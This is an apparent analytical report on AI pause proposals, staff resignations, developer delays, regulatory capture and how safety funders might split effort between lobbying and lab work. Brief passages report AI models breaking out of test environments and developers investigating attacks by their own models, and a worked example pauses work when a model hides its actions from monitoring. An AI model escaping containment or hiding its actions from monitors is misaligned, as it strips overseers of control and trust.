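The AI Futures Project wants a whole country to pause on similar terms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years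 of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If that lead is about seven months, the negotiators would have about that long to succeed. Lifland was replying to Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether the two plans compete

Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. If everyone followed SURA completely, Plan C would suffer. A few more people acting on a reasonable version of it might well help both plans, though he admits the effect is unclear. He also thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but that not every person or group has to.

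The size of the companies supports him. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so one resignation removes less than a tenth of a percent of its staff. The first few resignations probably get the most publicity, while the damage to the company's safety work grows with each departure. A handful of public resignations could therefore help both plans, but losing a whole safety team could do what Alexander fears.

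Alexander also says there is now a consensus in favour of SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities from which much of the AI safety field comes. But in an earlier poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, which a commenter described under *AI 132 Part 2: Actively Making It Worse*, only 26% wanted to stop or pause AI globally, and 13% wanted a pause even if it was unilateral. The respondents chose to take part, and opinion may have shifted during 2026, but it would have had to shift a long way to produce a consensus.

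Some of the disagreement arises because people are responding to different proposals. In Alexander's earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral pause, while the exasperated supporter proposes that both countries stop training new models. Irving makes much the same complaint about *Against SURA*.

### Whether a careful developer may race

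Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) applies a principle from Alexander's older essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because every developer can believe that it is the careful one and race to get ahead. Buterin thinks the plan is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win.

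*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply from Alexander, who says a mutual pause is his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies his second. If bargaining fails, he doesn't see why people should press the better side to surrender. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

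Pace, who helps run LessWrong, prefers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would surely arrest the citizens too. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

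These comparisons rest on different assumptions about how dangerous the careful side is. A Ukrainian victory doesn't threaten humanity, so Alexander's example suits a world where the careful developer is fairly safe and its rival is not. But Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, has said it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the company's own model could cause the disaster, winning is less valuable, and the break-even rule becomes more favourable to pausing.

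Irving's conditional pause passes Buterin's test better than Plan C does. If every developer promised to stay stopped as long as the others did, they could all stop, but they could not all succeed by following a rule to get ahead.

### Stopping too much or too little

Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than making sure we don't stop too much. She thinks excessive regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, and that badly designed rules often just slow things down, which is the less harmful mistake. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to become permanent, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

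The pseudonymous LessWrong author wolajacy disagrees about restarting AI development after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment and that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little money for the field. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

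Both outcomes have happened before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers around the world complied, then resumed under safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop trying to make bird flu more transmissible for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In nuclear power, by contrast, the American regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs were a large part of the reason. AI needs so much capital that it may resemble nuclear power more than biology, but one company pausing for a few weeks is unlikely to frighten investors away for decades.

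Grace is right that stopping too little is a worse mistake than stopping too much if a catastrophe is permanent and a delay isn't. This is a strong argument for a law or treaty that might turn out too strict. It's a weaker argument for one company acting alone, because if a more dangerous rival overtakes it, the world has still stopped too little.

### What resignations and letters have changed

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best evidence that quitting raises awareness. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, when chief executives of frontier developers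 also called for a slowdown. Amodei did so in his first essay on pacing.

The resignation was not solely responsible. AI models had been breaking out of test environments all summer, and Amodei may already have been planning the essay. Congress still didn't pass anything that month.

Coxon also had help from people who stayed. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Hubinger publicly confirmed that Anthropic's staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that the most senior employees are the most concerned. If every worried researcher had already left, nobody inside could have backed Coxon up, and it would have been easy to dismiss him as one unhappy former employee.

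The 2024 resignations changed contracts more than the pace of development. OpenAI dissolved Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike's team after they left, as Alexander would have predicted, and kept releasing new models. But the outcry that spring led it to end its gagging agreements with former staff. Anthropic started removing similar terms from its standard agreements on 1 June, according to a company statement in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*. Three days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn*, an open letter asking companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risks. California's SB 53 later protected some staff who raise such concerns.

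Leaving one developer often means joining or founding another. Leike went to Anthropic, which Amodei and his colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI. Those departures may have made the industry safer, but they didn't slow it down.

Employees have succeeded most clearly when they demanded something specific that managers could grant. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded by letting the contract expire, but Palantir took over the work and the project continued.

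*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest letter from AI company staff, asks for much less than SURA. It was published in July, and its website lists 1,171 signatories, though Nolan reports more than 1,300. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't ask any company to stop, and says each one is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include senior leaders such as Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

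Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the letter, though they were also investigating attacks by their own models. The letter's request for a programme to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development has had less success. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk about AI and report incidents to each other, but this isn't such a programme.

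### Whether rivals have followed a delay

There is no clear case yet of one frontier developer slowing down because another did.

| Delay | What happened next |
|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 in February 2019 | Two researchers release their own copy in August, and OpenAI releases the original in November |
| Anthropic holds back its first Claude model in summer 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic releases Claude the following March |
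| OpenAI pauses some training runs in August 2026 | Anthropic also pauses some training, but after incidents of its own |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 in November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model from November 2026 | No rival had announced a matching delay by early December |

Voluntary pauses can also be short or partial. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, and Heath both reported OpenAI's August pause on the 18th. Nolan reports that on the 28th OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

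None of these delays was a fair test of Irving's idea, because no company told its rivals what they would have to do for the delay to continue. Anthropic didn't publicise its decision in 2022, so nobody could have followed it. Anthropic disclosed the current delay on 30 November, after it had begun.

The current delay may also set Anthropic back less than it appears to. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said it would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research continues during the delay. In Lifland's model, the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days,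 though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. By contrast, keeping to Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its computers for something else anyway. An embedded evaluator could settle this by checking when the company originally planned to start.

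At the other extreme, *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars should close and say its product is too dangerous. Governments would find that very hard to ignore. But a commenter on the post predicted that many people would say the company had quit only because it couldn't win. A company can also send this signal only once, and it can't reopen if nobody responds.

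### Conditions to set in advance

A company deciding whether to pause will have a valuable model nearly ready and competitors close behind. An employee deciding whether to resign may have shares about to become worth a lot of money. Both are more likely to decide well if they have written down beforehand the conditions under which they would pause or resign.

Vague conditions for pausing or resigning are of little use. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project that came close to building AI more capable than people, and to help it instead. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But it didn't say who would estimate that chance or decide whether the other project was careful enough, and it has never acted on the promise.

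| Question | Developer considering a pause | Employee considering resignation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | An outside evaluator finds a specified defect that the company can't fix by a set date | The company breaks a specified safety rule or asks the employee to hide a danger |
| Who decides? | A board committee that the chief executive can't overrule | The employee, after consulting two people chosen in advance, at least one of them outside the company |
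| How long does it last? | A fixed number of weeks, longer only if others follow | Probably for good, so an internal complaint with a deadline comes first |
| What counts as others following? | Enough rivals stop the same kinds of work, and an outsider confirms it | Colleagues confirm the facts publicly or leave as well |
| What does the public hear? | The trigger, what has stopped and when it will restart | Facts the employee can lawfully disclose, and what would have changed their mind |

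The developer should take antitrust advice before publishing its conditions for rivals. It also has to decide how much of its work to stop. Halting only pretraining is a small sacrifice, but it gives rivals and governments less reason to take notice than halting all capability research would.

A safety organisation can draft a developer's pause policy, measure whether the trigger for a pause has been met, or check whether rivals have stopped, though it can't impose the pause itself. It can also keep dated copies of the conditions under which employees would resign, and help pay their legal costs if they leave.

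### An example with dates

Suppose a developer publishes a policy to pause work for eight weeks if a new model hides its actions from monitoring in more than 2 of 100 standard tests and the developer can't fix this within two weeks. It will extend the pause by another eight weeks if at least two of its four nearest rivals stop the same work within the first four weeks and let an outside evaluator confirm it.

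| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The evaluator reports that a new model hid its actions in 5 of 100 tests |
| 15 March | The company still can't fix the problem, so the board committee stops all capability research and announces why |
| 12 April | The evaluator reports which rivals have stopped |
| 10 May | Research resumes if fewer than two have stopped |
| 5 July | The next decision is due if two or more have stopped |

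During the pause, the company keeps selling its existing models, and its capability researchers work on the defect and on products. Suppose that by 12 April one rival has stopped and another has only praised the decision. This doesn't meet the condition, so research resumes on 10 May. Even then, staff can't use the defective model until it passes the test.

If the company started with a one-week lead over a rival that refused to stop, it is now about seven weeks behind. It should have decided in January whether the chance of others joining was worth falling that far behind. If not, it could have planned a shorter pause or stopped only pretraining.

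Suppose an employee wrote in January that she would resign if anyone overrode the committee. On 22 March the chief executive secretly restarts a training run. The employee complains to the board that day and asks for an answer within two weeks. On 5 April, having heard nothing, she resigns and says publicly that the company has broken its own pause. A lawyer should check her wording first, but she doesn't have to describe any confidential research, because the rule and the pause's planned end date are already public.

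## How to divide effort between the two strategies

Directors and funders of safety organisations have to decide how to divide next year's staff and money between campaigning for binding regulation and working with frontier labs. The best split depends partly on how each kind of work affects the other.

### How each strategy helps the other

People who have worked at a developer can tell legislators which precautions the company already takes, what they cost and which it skips. This helps with drafting rules. It also helps with persuasion, because a company can't easily call a rule impossible if its own staff say they already follow it.

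The prospect of a law helps safety staff in return, because extra testing puts their employer at much less of a disadvantage if rivals will soon have to do it too. Even a weak law like SB 53 can help a little, since it gives a developer's lawyers a reason to side with the safety team when someone wants to ignore the company's safety framework.

Without a law, some safety research could make things worse, because only careful developers may adopt the extra tests it recommends, and careless ones would then pull ahead. This risk applies only to precautions that take time or money. Techniques that also make models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, spread without a law.

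### How they get in each other's way

Evaluators who have seen a developer's private records usually can't quote them to a legislator, even when the developer's lobbyist says something the records contradict. They also know that the developer can end their access, so even without a threat they have a reason to stay out of lawsuits and away from bills the developer dislikes.

A company's support can damage a bill too. SB 1047's sponsors gave up a lot for Anthropic's lukewarm approval, and any endorsement from a developer lets opponents say that the developer wrote its own rules.

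Staff often move between safety organisations, developers and government. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith made the same move later that year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the government institute that is now CAISI. These moves take expertise to places that need it, but people may be less critical of a company they hope to join.

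Karpf expects this to happen to embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Matching lab salaries, he adds, would take money from funders who are themselves deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

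Research on other agencies is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and found that the prospect of a private job seemed to make enforcement more aggressive. The results probably differ because law firms want to hire people who have won hard cases, while patent applicants want lenient examiners. Evaluators who publish critical findings under their own names may be more like the lawyers. If only the company sees their work, they are probably more like the patent examiners, and it would make sense to bar them from joining that company for a year or two.

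### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Some people hope that groups demanding a global halt will make licensing or audits look moderate. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. But these groups could also have the opposite effect, if the public blames the whole movement for its most extreme members.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's aims and tactics were radical or moderate.

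| | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,116 | 1,656 |
| Radical aim | End all human consumption of animals | End all use of fossil fuels within a year |
| Radical tactics | Blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks with blood, sometimes advocating violence | Damaging company property, throwing stones at employees' cars |
| Support for the moderate group if the first group's tactics were moderate | 5.01 out of 7 | 69.3 out of 100 |
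| Support for the moderate group if the first group's tactics were radical | 5.25 out of 7 | 73.2 out of 100 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. The effect didn't depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

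In the animal rights experiment, support for the group using radical tactics fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as support for the moderates rose. Support for the wider cause didn't measurably change.

Other studies agree only in part. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments, with 485 and 455 people, using invented newspaper articles about protests over university catering and fracking. Radical protesters increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second they lost support themselves without helping the moderates. Researchers also surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But in six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and colleagues, described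 by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' cause.

These results give little support to donors who hope MIRI or PauseAI will make other groups look reasonable. Both have the radical aim of a halt, but they pursue it through books, lobbying and lawful protest. The tactics that produced the effect were intimidation and property damage, which safety organisations shouldn't want even if they might make moderates more popular.

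The experiments may also overstate the effect. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that participants read about both groups within a few minutes, which makes a contrast more likely, and that no opponent was trying to convince them the groups were the same. Opponents of AI regulation would try, and shared donors would make it easy. The experiments also measured public support, whereas an AI campaign often has to persuade one governor or a few senators. A funder should therefore judge a group that demands a halt by what it achieves itself.

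### The charge of regulatory capture

In the narrow sense, regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new company into the main US airline market. AI companies are usually accused of capture in the broader sense of shaping the rules themselves.

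David Sacks, who was the White House AI adviser until March 2026 and now leads the president's council of science advisers, has made the charge repeatedly. In July he objected to people calling Chinese open-weight models stolen technology, because American companies build on them. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told both companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

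Sacks is right that each company can slow down by itself, but his suggestion that they simply agree not to build superintelligence could expose them to antitrust lawsuits. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported a week later that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, based mainly on the companies' public statements. Governments can use both liability and regulation. The EU has its AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 its product liability rules also treat standalone software as a product.

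Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, also talks of a cartel, though he agrees that AI needs guardrails. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* compares the large developers' plans with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and 25 years later there were still only three. They later gave their highest rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

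Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gomez has an interest here too. But his comparison is a useful warning about the FRONTIER Act's licensed private assessors, whom developers would choose themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning an industry standards body, and that critics fear it will exclude smaller and open-source developers.

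Writers who disagree about almost everything else are also suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer companies.

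Karpf's version is harder to answer because he believes Amodei's concern is genuine. He still argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would make its rivals adopt tests and audits it already has. He also argues that Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce existing law against AI companies more aggressively.

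In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the cruder claim that companies invent the danger to sell products or shut out competitors, a plot he thinks would be incredibly stupid. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before working in technology, and that people such as Daniel Kokotajlo gave up or risked fortunes to warn about it.

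He lists Geoffrey Hinton among experts without ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so this example is weaker than he suggests. The survey and the early statements are still strong evidence that the concern is sincere. But sincerity doesn't rebut Karpf, because companies can sincerely fear AI and still favour the rules that suit them best. What they have lobbied for is more useful for judging whether they do.

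### What Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| Overriding state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed the ten-year ban on enforcing them | Asked the White House to shield developers from them |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked to comply by meeting federal or European standards |
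| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | A co-founder worried that the fines could hurt small companies; the company welcomed the weaker final version | Welcomed the weaker final version |

Neither company fought for the strongest version of any of these laws. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would prefer expensive duties that apply to everyone. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10% for a challenger with $200 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost little to comply with and exempt smaller developers from most duties, so they do little to shut out competitors.

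So far, developers have done more to weaken laws than to turn strict ones against their rivals. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, fits this pattern. That could change, because the laws safety organisations most want are also the easiest to abuse. An approval law lets officials keep a competitor out of the market. Campaigners can reduce this danger by supporting size thresholds, published criteria for licensing assessors and random assignment of assessors to developers. They should also disclose whether a company saw or edited a draft bill, since opponents will ask.

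Safety organisations can also shape rules for their own benefit. A law that requires outside evaluation creates a market for evaluators, so an evaluator that lobbies for such a law should disclose that it might earn money from it.

### Who funds AI safety organisations

The largest funders of AI safety non-profits are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They provide most of the money distributed by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. They were also early investors in Anthropic, where Moskovitz was a non-voting board observer.

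*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit. Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", so the investment hasn't stopped him from criticising the company. But the non-profit will have more to spend if the shares rise.

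Many organisations have some financial link with a developer, though the links differ a lot in strength.

| Organisation | A large source of money | Link with a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving, including a $36 million grant | Coefficient's main donors invested in Anthropic |
| Center for AI Safety | Past grants from Open Philanthropy | The same donors |
| METR | The Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors | Free use of developers' models |
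| Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin donated in 2021 | Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Public First | Anthropic | Direct funding |

These links will probably grow. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised more than $80 billion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*,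 expects the two listings to create the world's largest charities. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field.

It would also give many safety organisations a financial interest in Anthropic's share price. Suppose a group gets 60% of its budget from donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares and who give in proportion to that wealth. A law that cut the share price by 30% would then cost the group 18% of its budget. The group might campaign for the law anyway, but critics could fairly say it had a conflict of interest.

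Donors can reduce this conflict by selling their shares early and paying several years' grants in advance, with no conditions on what the recipient says. Organisations can limit how much they accept from people tied to any one developer. Refusing all such money would reduce the conflict further, but it might leave independent groups far smaller than the companies they are trying to check. Campaign groups and evaluators have the most to lose from looking dependent, so they should have first claim on money without such ties.

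### An example of allocation

Suppose a funder can pay for one more lobbyist or help place one more safety researcher at a developer. All the numbers here are invented. The lobbyist raises the chance that a particular law passes by 0.1 percentage points, and the law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 points. The expected gain is

0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points

The researcher cuts the risk from one developer by 0.05 points, and there is a 30% chance that this developer is the one that matters. The expected gain is

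0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 points

The researcher looks three times as valuable as the lobbyist. But the lobbyist looks more valuable if the lobbyist's effect is 0.5 percentage points, and other plausible changes also affect the comparison.

| What changes | Lobbyist | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| The lobbyist raises the law's chance by 0.5 points | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| The law only requires disclosure and cuts risk by 1 point | 0.001 | 0.015 |
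| The next candidate would have achieved 80% as much as the researcher | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Every developer adopts the researcher's methods | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The developer pays the researcher's salary, so the funder may be able to place several researchers for the price of one lobbyist. Returns also fall as numbers grow, since a tenth lobbyist on the same bill adds less than the first. This is a reason to fund some of each even if one looks better at the start.

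The example also leaves out how the strategies help each other. Suppose the law would make every developer use the safety methods that researchers invent, raising the chance that each researcher's work is used from 30% to 100%. If 100 researchers would each contribute 0.05 points when their work is used, the lobbyist's 0.1 percentage point increase in the law's chance of passing adds another 0.001 × 0.7 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.0035 points. This raises the lobbyist's expected contribution from 0.005 to 0.0085 points.

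### Which numbers deserve research

The lobbyist's effect is the most useful number to investigate, because nobody knows it well and it could easily fall on either side of the break-even point, 0.3 percentage points. Suppose a funder thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. On average the lobbyist is worth 0.015 points, the same as the researcher. A funder that learned the true figure first could choose the researcher if it was 0.1 and the lobbyist if it was 0.5, for an average of 0.020. It could therefore spend up to a quarter of its budget on finding out and still do no worse, provided the investigation gave a clear answer.

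Research could give a rough estimate of a group's influence on legislation. A funder could interview legislators' staff about recent bills, including staff who opposed them, and ask which clauses would have been missing without the group. It could also support several similar campaigns in randomly chosen states and compare the results with those in other states, though few states offer a fair comparison.

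A law's effect is easier to check than the effect of a researcher inside a lab. An outside expert can list the serious AI incidents of 2026, starting with the attack on Hugging Face, and judge which ones the bill as written would have prevented. To estimate the researcher's effect, the funder should ask the hiring manager how good the second-choice candidate was and check how often rival labs have adopted the team's earlier work.

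More precise estimates of the total risk of catastrophe would help much less with this choice. If every risk figure in the example doubled, both gains would double and the ranking of the two strategies would stay the same.

### Specialisation

One organisation can rarely campaign against a company and keep close access to it. Suppose a group has ten lobbyists who each add 0.005 points, and placing a researcher inside a developer would add 0.015 points but make the lobbyists 20% less effective. The group would lose 0.01 points from its lobbying, so it would still gain overall. With 20 lobbyists it would lose 0.02 points, and it would do better to leave the placement to another organisation.

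Most organisations should choose one role, while a large funder can support several kinds. Separate organisations can still help each other. An evaluator can publish reports that a legislator's staff can use, and a campaign group can ask former lab employees to check whether a bill would work in practice. If one organisation does both, it should at least have separate managers and budgets, and its lobbyists shouldn't see confidential material from developers.

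Specialists can become too attached to their own approach. A funder is better placed to notice this, unless it takes all its advice from people on one side.

### Timing

If dangerous AI is a year away, a law whose main duties start 18 months after it passes will come too late, and work inside the developers is worth more. A longer timeline favours law, because a law can bind companies that don't exist yet. If a law would take two years to pass and take effect, and there is a 40% chance that the critical period comes first, the lobbyist's gain falls from 0.005 to 0.003. The researcher also needs time to become useful, though probably less than the law needs.

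Some opportunities have known dates, such as the start of the new Congress in January 2027 and state legislatures' deadlines for introducing bills. Others follow unpredictable incidents. Congress's interest in AI safety in September 2026 lasted only a few weeks, so a policy group might hold 10–15% of its budget and agreed bill text in reserve for the next such opportunity. Insiders often have to wait up to six months after a listing to sell their shares, so much of the new money may not arrive until mid-2027, and organisations shouldn't hire based on pledges.

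### A yearly review

Each January, an organisation can write down what it expects from each part of its work. A campaign group might predict a 40% chance that its bill leaves committee by June with its audit requirement intact. A placement programme might predict that at least one of its people will delay a release or get a rival to adopt a method. In December, someone with no financial or social ties to a developer should compare these predictions with the results.

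The review should shift money between the two strategies gradually, perhaps by no more than a fifth of the budget in a year, because relationships with legislators and companies take time to build. Some events would justify a faster change, such as a developer ending an evaluator's access, a bill losing every duty except disclosure, or evaluators finding that AI research has sped up sharply again.

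One year's outcome is weak evidence of whether the original estimate was right. A bill with a 20% chance of passing fails four times out of five, and no reviewer could tell from the result whether a lobbyist had raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points. It's more useful to check whether legislators adopted the group's wording, whether they asked for its help again, and whether a company gave up anything because of the people placed there.
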